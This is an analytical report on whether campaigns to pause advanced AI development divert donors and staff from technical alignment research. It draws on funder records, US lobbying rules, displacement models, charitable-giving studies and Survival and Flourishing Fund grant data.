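# Whether AI pause advocacy draws money and people from alignment research

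## The campaign groups, the funders and the question

Pause advocacy is campaigning, lobbying or public communication whose main demand is to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Technical alignment research is scientific work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on detecting when they do not. Both stem from the worry that people may build AI they cannot control, and they share some donors and recruit from overlapping groups of people. This has led to a dispute over whether the campaigns take money and people from research. Some writers openly want donors to move away from research. One post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is titled *Stop donating to AI safety research*. The opposite view is that the campaigns mostly bring in donors and recruits whom research would never have reached.

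### Four kinds of work

An alignment researcher trains and tests AI models, often inside the companies that build them. A pause campaigner organises protests, briefs legislators and teaches volunteers to write to their representatives. A good deal of work falls between these two, and people classify it as either. They often cite evidence about this work in arguments where it is not relevant.

AI governance research is the study of laws, institutions and agreements for AI, as distinct from campaigning for them. The two can be hard to tell apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications in use. The paper is research, although its subject is a pause. Campaigners then use such work. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that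 the group generally defers to other organisations for draft treaty texts.

Other AI policy advocacy asks for measures short of a pause, such as safety testing, transparency or liability laws. Some organisations do both kinds of advocacy. PauseAI UK wants a global pause, but it has also launched a campaign for a British AI liability bill. Its best-known open letter criticised Google DeepMind for failing to keep its existing safety commitments, and more than 60 UK politicians signed it.

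Any count of the money and people going to pause advocacy depends on how the work is labelled. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a funding listing, puts technical safety research and "governance and policy" under separate headings. Growth under the second heading could come from legal scholars, lobbyists for testing rules or, in principle, pause campaigners, so a reader who took all of it for pause advocacy would overstate the rivalry, perhaps by a lot. Career moves can be misread in the same way, since a scientist who leaves a laboratory for a think tank has usually gone into governance research. Field-building (training, recruiting and supporting people to work on AI safety) contributes to all four kinds of work and has its own heading in the listing.

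### The campaign groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The group's international body, PauseAI Global, is a Dutch foundation with charity status. In March, PauseAI Global (2026) adopted a charter that calls for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place, and says the group does not want a permanent stop.

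PauseAI Global receives grants but does not fund alignment research. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists its sources of income as donations, merchandise and grant applications, and Fortune names the Future of Life Institute as its largest single funder. The money it gives out stays within the movement. Volunteers can apply for "MicroGrants" to run events or make content, and these came to a little over €40,000 when PauseAI last tallied them on its roadmap. New national chapters get seed money, and PauseAI Global long covered all the costs of PauseAI UK, lately about £100,000 a year. So if PauseAI takes any money from research, it does so through its donors' decisions about where to give.

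PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate legal entity with only informal ties to the other chapters. It concentrates on grassroots lobbying and reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails to them. It too depends on gifts, including one of $200,000 listed in the Future of Life Institute's grant notice *PauseAI US* (2026).

ControlAI works in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, gives the group's aim as an international prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more powerful than any person or institution. The group calls this a ban, but this report counts it as pause advocacy because it is a demand to halt development. ControlAI mainly briefs legislators one at a time, and its *Superintelligent AI* reports more than 400 briefed since November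 2024. Miotti and colleagues, who are asking for $50 million a year, estimate the chance of success with that budget at roughly 10%.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, is the hardest of the groups to classify. It was founded in 2000 and says it was the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem. MIRI now argues that AI development should stop until someone solves that problem. Its two teams work on communications and governance, and the governance work includes the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A grant to MIRI may therefore pay for campaigning, governance research or both.

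Besides these four, the movement includes Stop AI, a smaller group that has taken direct action against OpenAI. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered a nationwide protest in October that called for a freeze on rapid AI development.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) also reported directing more than $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. Because it funds about a dozen causes, including malaria and farm animal welfare, money it declines to spend on AI campaigning may go to one of those rather than to alignment research.

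The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which part-time recommenders assess applicants and wealthy individuals provide the money. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has financed it since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder for the main 2026 round. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) summarises Tallinn's published priorities. They include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which are close to what pause campaigners want, and more technical aims such as safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

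Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 and has sat on its board ever since. PauseAI took its name from FLI's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. FLI says that its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and that he has no role in its decisions. FLI runs its own campaigns as well as making grants, so its grants to PauseAI may well come out of money that it would otherwise have spent on those campaigns.

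Tallinn and Moskovitz have each backed more than one of these organizations. This overlap makes it plausible that pause advocacy has drawn resources from alignment research, but does not show that this has happened.

### What "at research's expense" would mean

Displacement is the part of a new activity's money or staff that would otherwise have gone to alignment research. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a pause group. If, without that group, she would have given $30,000 to an alignment laboratory and $50,000 to some other campaign, and kept the remaining $20,000, displacement is $30,000. With a different donor it could be nothing or the full $100,000, and the public record of the grant would be the same.

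Campaigns may also add to research. If the group's publicity reaches a new donor who gives the laboratory $40,000, research comes out $10,000 ahead. In general the net effect on research is

A − d × G

where G is the money that goes to the campaign, d is the share of it that research would otherwise have received, and A is the research money that the campaign attracts. Those who think the campaigns feed on research believe that d is large and A small. Those who think the campaigns enlarge the whole believe the reverse. Grant lists give a fair idea of G, but neither d nor A appears in them.

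Budget trends can't show whether campaigns draw money from research either. Campaigns could be displacing a lot of research funding even while both budgets rise, because research budgets might have risen faster without them. Research budgets can also fall without any displacement, for example because a donor's shares lost value. Any displacement may also be delayed, since a donor who pays for a campaign out of savings takes nothing from this year's research but may have less to give to research later.

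The same reasoning applies to people. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and, Fortune reports, came to AI campaigning from a wildlife think tank, so her job at PauseAI US probably did not take a scientist away from alignment research. Someone who resigns from an AI company's safety team to campaign is much more likely to be a loss to the field. Even then, the field loses less than one researcher's work if the company hires a replacement who is nearly as good.

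Fungibility also complicates the question of money, because one donor's gift tends to free another donor's money for something else. Suppose an alignment laboratory needs $1 million and Anna intends to pay all of it. Ben, who cares only about research, gives the laboratory $300,000. Anna now pays $700,000 and sends the spare $300,000 to a pause campaign. Ben appears in the records as a funder of research, but the laboratory has exactly what it would have had without him, and the campaign has $300,000 more. Likewise, a gift to a campaign can end up paying for research.

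Donors sometimes set terms that work against this. When Lightcone Commons, a platform for joint grant rounds, launched in July 2026, its tentative list of funders showed Tallinn giving $10 million on condition that others gave another $10 million. Under such a condition, a second donor's gift brings in Tallinn's money instead of freeing it for other uses.

### What US tax law allows

Some money cannot move freely between research and campaigns because US law treats them differently. Most American research charities are 501(c)(3) organisations. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in exchange the charities may do only limited lobbying. By default, lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a vague limit that the IRS, the federal tax authority, applies case by case, counting the time of volunteers as well as paid staff.

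Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a numerical limit instead. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. The allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million on those purposes. At most a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a law, rather than direct lobbying, which means approaching legislators or their staff. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its exempt purposes could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, including at most $62,500 on grassroots lobbying. It pays a 25% tax on any excess and can lose its exemption if it overspends heavily over four years. These limits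 are current, and Political Law Briefing (2026) gave the same rules in June.

The lobbying limits constrain pause advocacy less than one might expect. Under the numerical test, lobbying that costs nothing does not count, as Tax Notes explains, which helps a group whose volunteers make the calls. Much campaigning is also not lobbying in the legal sense. A book or a march about the dangers of AI falls outside both definitions if it does not argue for or against particular legislation. PauseAI US is itself a 501(c)(3), and FLI described its $200,000 grant as support for public awareness and community engagement.

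Groups that want to lobby on a larger scale use a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, which may lobby without a dollar limit in pursuit of its purposes but whose donors get no charitable deduction. ControlAI's US arm is one, according to ControlAI's *About Us*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for measures short of a pause, is another. The two forms are easy to confuse, and the post *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* includes PauseAI US, which is not a 501(c)(4).

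Private foundations face the tightest rules. They pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying or earmark for it, although they may give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limits. Money already in a foundation can therefore fund alignment experiments but not ControlAI's lobbying of Congress, so spending it on research takes nothing from that lobbying. Lobbying can still take money from research, because a donor who writes a personal cheque to a 501(c)(4) could have sent the same sum to a research charity and claimed a tax deduction. Very rich donors often have both foundation money and personal money. They can fund research from the foundation and lobbying from their own accounts, in which case the tax rules may affect little more than which account they use for each.

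Whether pause advocacy draws money from alignment research depends on how much of the money donated to the campaigns would otherwise have gone to that research, and how much new research money the campaigns bring in. Whether it draws people depends on how many of those now working on the campaigns would otherwise be doing alignment research, and how many researchers first came to the field because of a campaign.

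## Economic models and studies of other causes

The two sides of the dispute tend to rely on different models. In the fixed-pool model, every dollar that goes to a pause campaign is one less for alignment research. In the growing-pool model, campaigns bring research new donors and recruits. Both are special cases of the earlier formula for the net effect on research.

### A formula for money

Worked out per dollar of advocacy, that formula becomes

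change in research money = A × (m − s)

A is now the money that goes to the campaign, s is the share of it that research would otherwise have received (called d earlier), and m is the new research money that each advocacy dollar attracts. In the fixed-pool model, s is 1 and m is 0, so research loses all of A. In the pure growing-pool model, s is 0 and m is positive. Between these cases, research gains money if m is larger than s and loses money if m is smaller, and A affects only the size of the gain or loss. The numbers below are invented.

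| Campaign | A | s | m | Change in research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for by existing AI safety donors, little public reach | $10 million | 0.60 | 0.05 | −$5.5 million |
| Mixed funding, some reach | $10 million | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Paid for mostly by newcomers, wide reach | $10 million | 0.05 | 0.20 | +$1.5 million |

s is an average over donors who may differ widely. Suppose a campaign raises $4 million from people who already fund AI safety and would have given half of it to research, and $6 million from newcomers who would have given 5% of it to research. Research then loses $2 million from the first group and $0.3 million from the second, which makes s 0.23. A campaign that starts with money from existing AI safety funders and later attracts new donors could reduce research funding at first and increase it afterwards. m can also change over time, and it can be negative if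 a campaign deters people who would have funded research.

Whether total giving is fixed is a separate question from whether research loses money. A donor who gives away exactly $100 million a year might pay for a pause campaign by cutting her malaria grants, in which case total giving is fixed and s is zero. Another campaign might raise $10 million, of which $6 million is new to charity and $4 million comes out of alignment laboratories' budgets. Total giving then grows by $6 million, but research loses $4 million. Most studies of other charities measure total giving, so they bear on s less directly than a reader would expect from their titles.

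### The same formula for people

For people, the formula also needs a term for replacements. Let N be the number of people who take campaign jobs, s the share of them who would otherwise be doing alignment research, p the chance that someone as good fills the research post instead, and m the number of new researchers who enter the field for each campaigner hired. Then

change in researchers = N × (m − s × (1 − p))

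Suppose campaigns hire 40 people, a quarter of whom (ten) would otherwise have been alignment researchers. If p is 0.6, equally good researchers fill six of the ten places, and the field loses four researchers. If the campaigns' publicity brings in two new researchers (m = 0.05), the net loss is two, but if it brings in six (m = 0.15), the field gains two.

For this to work, the replacement has to come from outside alignment research, because hiring from another laboratory only moves the vacancy. p also depends on whether the field is short of money or people. It is high where laboratories turn away strong applicants because they cannot pay them, since the next applicant takes over the salary, and low where laboratories have money but cannot find anyone good enough. Estimating the losses of money and people separately and adding them would therefore be a mistake, because a field short of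 people does not lose much when it loses a little money, and a field short of money can usually replace someone who leaves.

### Green-Lowe's staffing argument

Some advocates argue that people should move from research to campaigning, whether or not they are doing so now. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, argued this in detail in 2025. He had a stake in the argument because most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund his group. He counted more than three AI governance researchers for every advocate in the United States, and he thinks advocates should outnumber researchers.

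Green-Lowe argues that AI companies have strong incentives to release systems too early, and that ignorance is not the main obstacle to AI governance. Political pressure can change those incentives, but a paper on its own cannot. Research helps by making advocates more effective, so he sees advocates as the core workers and researchers as their support. He compares this to a building site. A crew of a thousand can use a full-time surveyor, because the surveyor makes everyone more productive, but two friends building houses on the same land would be foolish to have one of them only survey.

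A simple production function captures this:

Y = C × (1 + b × S)

Here Y is output, C is the number of core workers, S is the number of support workers, and b is the amount by which each support worker raises the output of every core worker. An extra support worker adds b × C to output, which is small when there are few core workers, while an extra core worker adds 1 + b × S, which is large when there are many support workers.

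In an invented field of 60 advocates and 180 researchers, with b at 0.02, output is 60 × 4.6, or 276. One more researcher would add 1.2, and one more advocate would add 4.6. Turning 60 of the researchers into advocates would raise output to 408, and output is highest when the 240 people are split into 145 advocates and 95 researchers. A researcher who spends six months retraining as an advocate and six months working as one adds about 2.3 in that first year, compared with 1.2 for remaining a researcher. With the same b, a field of fewer than 50 people has the highest output when it has no researchers.

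The conclusion does not depend on these particular numbers. If S researchers support C advocates and each advocate produces g(S), total output is C × g(S). At the best split, moving one person between the teams gains nothing, so C × g′(S) = g(S), where g′(S) is what one more researcher adds to each advocate's output. If each researcher adds no more than the one before, g(S) is at least S × g′(S), so C is at least S. Under those assumptions, the support team should never outnumber the core team, as Green-Lowe says.

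Green-Lowe extends the argument to chains of support. People who draft bills help advocates, people who comment on proposals help drafters, and theorists help commentators. Each link multiplies the benefit by another small number. With 60 advocates, 20 drafters and b at 0.02 for each link, another drafter adds 1.2 and the first commentator adds about 0.5. He would have perhaps 10% or 20% of the field draft bills, and he urges most of the others to become advocates or at least write things an advocate could use.

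The model looks weak in two places, even for governance research. First, research lasts. A survey is good for one site, but advocates in other states can use the same draft law, as can advocates five years from now, so C ought to include them. Second, some research is worth very little until it is finished. A treaty to stop large training runs needs a way to check that countries are complying, and half a method may be no better than none. Returns then rise instead of falling until the work is done, and the proof above no longer holds. Green-Lowe would presumably reply that many finished proposals have gone unused for years because nobody took them to a legislator.

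The argument does not carry over to technical alignment research if an unsolved technical problem would remain after a pause. Green-Lowe does not claim that it does. He has said that he has no complaint about technical research, and he expects companies to adopt most good safety techniques soon after someone invents them. An alignment researcher is mostly not trying to make advocates more persuasive. She is working on a problem that somebody has to solve before anyone can safely build the systems in question, and a pause gives her more time to do it. A rough model of that situation is

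W = R × (t + e)

where W is the amount of alignment research done before dangerous systems arrive, R the number of researchers, t the years available without a pause, and e the extra years that campaigners win. With 500 researchers and five years, W is 2,500 researcher-years. A campaign that wins one more year adds 500, as much as hiring another 100 researchers for the original five years. With only 50 researchers the same campaign adds 50.

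In this model the campaigners are the support workers. Their value grows with the number of researchers who can use the time a pause would provide, so by Green-Lowe's arithmetic it would then be better to keep the research side larger. Several pause groups seem committed to something like this view, since MIRI wants development to stop until someone solves alignment and PauseAI Global says it does not want a permanent stop. Someone who thinks people should never build superintelligence has less reason to accept it.

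Green-Lowe discusses where people would do the most good and does not address where campaigners come from. Most people who took his advice would come from governance research, and the number of alignment researchers would stay the same.

### Disaster appeals in Britain

Economists have estimated something close to s for other charities by studying events that suddenly raised giving to one cause. The richest data are British. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) studied 107,559 people who gave through accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation, which work like current accounts but can only be used to give to charities. The records cover every gift from June 2009 to July 2014, about 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities.

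In that period the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella body for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals after events such as the Haiti earthquake. Scharf and colleagues compared giving in the 20 weeks after each appeal with giving at other times, controlling for factors such as the season, the day of the week and public holidays. The appeals came at different times of year, so seasonal habits are less likely to explain the result.

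Giving to the aid charities was nearly five times its usual level in the first five weeks and about 71% above it over all 20 weeks. Giving to all other charities rose by about 10% in the first five weeks, fell below its usual level in the next five, and was almost exactly at its usual level over the 20 weeks. Total giving rose by almost 7%. If the aid charities had taken all their extra money from other charities, giving to those others would have fallen by about 4.5%, which the data rule out.

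These figures give a rough value for s. Scharf and colleagues report in their appendix that the account holders normally gave a little over £10,000 a day to the aid charities and between £136,000 and £158,000 a day to all others, depending on the baseline used. A 71% rise on the first figure is about £7,500 a day. The estimated change for the other charities is a fall of 0.8%, or a little over £1,000 a day, which puts s at around 0.15. But the standard error on that 0.8% is 1.7 percentage points, and the other charities receive so much more money that a small error in the percentage changes s a lot. The 95% range for s runs from about −0.5, which would mean that the appeals helped other charities, to 0.7 or even 0.9. The true range is probably narrower, because averaging over the weeks understates how much the first rush of giving brought in. Still, the study is much better evidence against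 full displacement than for zero displacement.

Although total giving grew, gifts to health charities were about 5% below normal over the 20 weeks. Scharf and colleagues found no clear overall fall in the other categories they checked, and with six categories, one such result could be chance. If the fall is real, part of the growth in total giving came from money diverted from health charities, and the same could happen to alignment research.

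More encouragingly, a study of Britain's two main telethons found that donations rose afterwards to both the telethon charities and other charities. The other charities did not lose these gains over the ten weeks the study covered.

### When one cause takes from another

Scharf and colleagues explain these patterns with a model in which people give partly for the satisfaction of giving, which economists call "warm glow". An appeal makes each pound given to one charity more satisfying. People then give more in total, but they also switch towards that charity from others. Whether another charity gains or loses depends on two numbers. One is γ, which measures how strongly giving as a whole responds when it becomes more satisfying (taken here as a positive number). The other is σ, which measures how readily donors treat one charity as a stand-in for another. The other charity loses when σ is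 larger than γ. For small changes, the model implies that

% change in gifts to the other charity = f × (γ − σ) × % rise in satisfaction per pound

where f is the share of giving that goes to the charity with the appeal. Say that f is 0.2, γ is 1.5 and the appeal makes giving 10% more satisfying. If donors see the charities as quite different and σ is 1.2, the other charity gains 0.6%. If they see them as near-equivalents and σ is 3, it loses 3%.

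This is a reason to be careful about applying the British result to AI. Few people see earthquake relief and cancer research as two ways of doing the same thing, but a donor who worries about losing control of AI may well see a pause campaign and an alignment laboratory that way. If so, s should be higher than in the disaster studies. It could also be lower for some donors, because a person who thinks alignment research is hopeless, or that it mainly helps companies sell AI, would not have funded it anyway.

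The reason gifts to other charities rose at first is still unclear, and it matters for m. If a public appeal reminds people to give in general, a loud pause campaign might also prompt gifts to alignment research. Sarah Smith favoured this kind of explanation in an American Economic Association interview, *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022). The working paper argued against it, because the rise occurred only among people who gave to disaster relief at some point, and a general reminder should have led others to give more too. Either way, the rise did not last, because donors were mostly making gifts earlier than they otherwise would have. A research group that saw donations jump during a pause campaign would need to wait some months before counting the increase as new money.

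### Donations after tornadoes

The best American evidence comes from a study of tornadoes, *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020). Deryugina and Marx combined tax records for about 27,000 postal areas between 2002 and 2017 with the paths of the 327 tornadoes that killed someone in those years. They looked at places in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, where people would hear about the damage without suffering it. Tornadoes are hard to predict, so a change in giving there in a tornado year is unlikely to have another cause.

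Each additional death raised total giving in those places by an estimated $2.21 million (standard error $1.09 million), with a 95% range from just above zero to about $4.3 million. Deryugina and Marx then checked the tax filings of charities based in the same places, because they expected these charities to lose income if donors were moving money around. The estimated change in the charities' income was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

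The tax data cover only people who list their deductions, about 30% of households, but those households account for about 84% of individual giving. More seriously, the records show how much people gave but not to whom. If a family in one part of Oklahoma helped tornado victims in another and skipped its usual cheque to a national cancer charity, the displacement would not show up in the data. The study does establish fairly well that people do not simply divide a fixed charity budget.

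It is less clear how far this applies to pause advocacy, because a tornado creates a new need, while a pause campaign offers a new way to deal with a danger that some donors were already paying researchers to work on. Deryugina and Marx expect their result to hold for other disasters and similar shocks, but leave open whether it holds for other causes and kinds of giving.

In many laboratory experiments, people who get a reason to give to one charity give less to the others, although participants usually choose among very few charities. Deryugina and Marx quote a 2019 review in which Laura Gee and Jonathan Meer called the evidence "decidedly mixed" on whether people have a fixed budget for giving. Deryugina and Marx also mention a survey in which nearly 80% of American households said that disaster gifts had not changed their other giving, but they point out that people may not like to admit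 cutting back. The same would apply to AI safety donors if they were surveyed.

The closest research to a comparison of advocacy and research funding is on political and charitable giving. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, by Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which people gave more to charity and less to politics after receiving information on the importance of charitable giving. Information on the importance of political campaigns had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in records of gifts to the American Red Cross and to political campaigns. This counts against the idea that people have separate budgets for politics and charity. However, pause groups are not election candidates, and the donors in these studies were not choosing between two ways to make AI safe.

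### Competition inside social movements

The sociologists Zald and McCarthy (1979), in *Social Movement Industries*, treated the groups in a movement much as an economist treats the firms in an industry, as organisations that both compete and cooperate. On this view, two groups can want the same outcome and still compete for the same donors.

Soule and King (2008), in *Competition and resource partitioning in three social movement industries*, tested whether protest organisations in the American peace, women's and environmental movements cope with rivals by becoming different from them. Where competition was stronger, organisations settled on narrower goals and tactics. However, specialised organisations were less likely to survive, except in movements dominated by a few organisations.

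A group that only calls for a pause is a specialist in this sense, and so is a laboratory that only does technical research. Specialising may give each its own supporters and so reduce s. But the study measured what organisations did and how long they lasted, so it cannot show whether the money that sustained one would otherwise have gone to another. A laboratory can also lose a good deal of funding without closing.

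Whether new groups form may also depend on which groups already exist. Minkoff (1995) studied the founding of national African American protest, advocacy and service organisations between 1955 and 1985. She found some support for the idea that existing groups of one type influenced the founding of others, but outside funding and the level of protest also mattered. So a research group that appears soon after a burst of campaigning may have formed because of the campaign, or because a funder had become interested in both campaigning and research.

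### The income of civil rights groups

The best-known evidence that radicals can bring in money for others comes from Herbert Haines's 1988 book on the American civil rights movement. Haines used income from outside supporters to test whether radical black organisations had hurt the moderate ones. He ranked seven organisations from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), and collected what he could find on their outside income from 1952 to 1970.

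Morgan's (1990) review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, reports that the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 onwards and that the movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, two of the more radical groups, fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money, because white donors who had once found the moderates alarming now preferred them to the radicals. That would mean a large m in the formula.

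The data are poor. Morgan points out that 46% of the income figures are estimated or missing. Even with perfect figures, two trends in the expected directions would not show that one caused the other. Sympathy for civil rights was growing in those years for many reasons.

Part of what Haines saw may also have been donors moving their money from one group to another within the movement. JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support* reported in late 1966 that contributions to Martin Luther King's organisation had fallen from $1.5 million in 1965 to under $1 million. SNCC's were 40% to 45% below normal for that time of year, while the NAACP, the largest of the moderate groups, was reaching a new peak. If donors were leaving the radicals for the NAACP, the moderates gained without any increase in the movement's total funding. The AI equivalent would be donors who try a pause group, dislike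 it and move to research. Research would gain, but only once and by no more than those donors had been giving.

Decisions by a few Ford Foundation officials could account for a good part of the trend. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that the foundation's largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to the Urban League and the NAACP, because the foundation preferred established organisations. The officials may have been reacting to the radicals, as Haines's theory predicts, or they may have preferred such organisations anyway.

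Haines compared groups that made milder and stronger demands on the same politicians, so the natural moderate counterpart to the NAACP in AI is an organisation that lobbies for safety testing or liability laws. If pause campaigns make such groups look reasonable, the extra money would go to other AI policy advocacy, and alignment research might get none of it.

### When a few donors supply most of the money

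The disaster and tornado studies average over a very large number of people. Individual donors differ in whether they cut their other gifts, but the average across the public is stable. An average means less in AI safety, which gets much of its money from a handful of donors. If one person provides half of a field's funding, s depends mostly on how that person makes decisions, and it can change when she hires a new adviser.

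The British study largely leaves such people out. Scharf and colleagues do cover generous donors. Just over half of their account holders would rank in the top tenth of British givers, and people who gave more than £1,330 in a month contributed 43% of the money. But they note that their data include few million-pound donors, who gave nearly £2 billion in Britain in 2016 to only about 300 charities. Scharf and colleagues set these donors aside as irrelevant to most charities, but such donors are very relevant to alignment research.

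Very large donors also tend to plan. Someone who gives to earthquake relief after watching the news probably has no annual budget for it, but a foundation often has a budget for AI and staff who compare each proposal with the next best one. A foundation might spend exactly $100 million a year on AI safety, including $80 million on alignment research. If it gives $5 million to a pause group and trims everything else in proportion, research loses $4 million and s is 0.8. If it instead has no fixed AI budget and funds every proposal that its staff rate above a certain standard, the same grant takes nothing from research this year and s is zero. An estimate of 0.15 from ordinary British donors would be wrong in both cases.

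Large donors can watch each other's giving in a way that small donors cannot, so fungibility matters more among them. One donor may also follow another into campaigning, so that a single grant moves several times its own value. Warm-glow models leave out these reactions because the donors in them care about the act of giving and ignore whether someone else has already given.

A dominant funder can also change what an organisation does without any money moving between organisations. Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* links a major shift in the NAACP's agenda in the early twentieth century to the Garland Fund, its biggest funder at the time. If a large AI donor lost interest in technical work, a group that did both research and campaigning might do less research, and grant records would not show the change because the group's income would stay the same.

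## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provides the best public record of large donors choosing between pause campaigns and alignment research. Both kinds of group apply to the same annual round, the same evaluators can consider them all, and SFF publishes each grant with the donor's name. In its 2026 main round, SFF recommended 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, one of them to PauseAI Global.

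### How the S-Process works

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs it.

An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) usually needs a speculation grant before entering the main round. Around 40 "speculators", chosen by Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away quickly. A speculation grant guarantees entry to the main round, and SFF says more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A pause group therefore needs to persuade only one speculator to be evaluated. The grant counts towards the amount the main round recommends, and if that amount is smaller than the grant, the group keeps the difference.

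The part-time recommenders then read the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant already has from the round. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves. The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. Software uses the funder's curves to set the recommenders' budgets and the recommenders' curves to divide those budgets among applicants. Each successive dollar goes wherever its stated value is highest. The funder can make some final changes by hand.

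Suppose a recommender has $800,000 to allocate. She values the first dollar to an alignment laboratory at 10 points, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. She values the first dollar to a pause group at 6 points, falling steadily to zero at $600,000. The laboratory gets the first $400,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 6 points, and the two split the remaining $400,000 equally. The laboratory ends up with $600,000 and the pause group with $200,000. If the pause group had not applied, the laboratory would have received all $800,000, so the pause group's entire grant came from money that would have gone to alignment research.

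If the recommender also considers a think tank that she rates the same as the pause group, the laboratory gets $533,000 and the other two get $133,000 each. Without the pause group, the laboratory would get $600,000, so it now loses only half of what the pause group receives. If the funder raises her budget because the pause group appeals to him, the laboratory may lose nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) budgets seem to be flexible. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records about $2 million for the first round in 2019, and every main round since late 2022 has exceeded SFF's estimate. The 2024 round distributed $19.86 million against an estimate of $5 million to $15 million. For 2026, SFF expected $14 million to $28 million, and the total was $63.64 million, including some speculation grants larger than the final recommendations. Good applications may lead Tallinn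 to give money he would otherwise have kept, or SFF may publish cautious estimates.

A few recommenders can greatly change how much money one group receives. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), there were twelve recommenders that year, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. MIRI received $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from the Freedom Track. The Main Track, whose recommenders included MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon and its president Nate Soares, contributed $46,000. A different choice of three people for the Freedom Track could have left MIRI with very little. In 2026 that track accounted for $31.22 million, about half the round, although SFF had planned on $2 million to $4 million.

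Since 2025 some of the money has come as matching pledges, which the funder pays only if other donors give too. At a rate of 1x, each outside dollar releases one of the funder's, up to a limit. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025. In 2026 they came to about $9.0 million, all from Tallinn. SFF wants the pledges to bring in new donors, and its algorithm boosted 2025 applicants who accepted them.

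A matching pledge can also draw money away from alignment research without the loss appearing in SFF's list of grants. For example, a donor might move $50,000 from an alignment laboratory to a pause group so that SFF will match it. Most of MIRI's 2025 award, $1.39 million, was a matching pledge. The PauseAI Global grant had no matching condition.

### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn's published priorities, as Manifund summarises them, include restrictions on AI such as speed limits, off-switches, data-centre certifications, liability laws, labelling requirements and veto committees. They also include constructive work on safety specifications, hardware controls, AI that assists human intelligence, AI healthcare technology and "positive moralities".

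Speed limits are the only item on Tallinn's list plainly aimed at slowing development, and a group could lobby for most of the other restrictions without wanting a pause. The list also includes little alignment research in the usual sense, although safety specifications come close. Campaigners therefore do not have to win Tallinn over from funding research. If he stopped funding a pause group, his stated priorities suggest that the money might go to a liability campaign or a hardware project at least as readily as to an alignment laboratory. The list is only guidance, however, and recommenders may support work outside it.

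### Sorting three years of grants

SFF does not label its grants by type of work, so any totals depend on how the grants are sorted. The totals here count each grant in full, including any matching pledge, under the recipient's main activity, or under the type of project if the grant names one. Technical research covers alignment theory, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous behaviour and mathematically verified software. Organisations that mostly brief governments, bring legal cases or press for laws count as policy advocacy, and those that mostly publish studies or convene experts count as governance research. Everything else, including field-building, journalism, biosecurity, longevity, computer hardware security and recipients whose work is unclear, goes in the last row. MIRI has its own row because its general support could pay for either campaigning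 or governance research.

| Main-round recommendations, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI bodies | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| MIRI, general support | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Other AI policy advocacy | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| AI governance research | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Technical research | 4.3 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Everything else | 7.7 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
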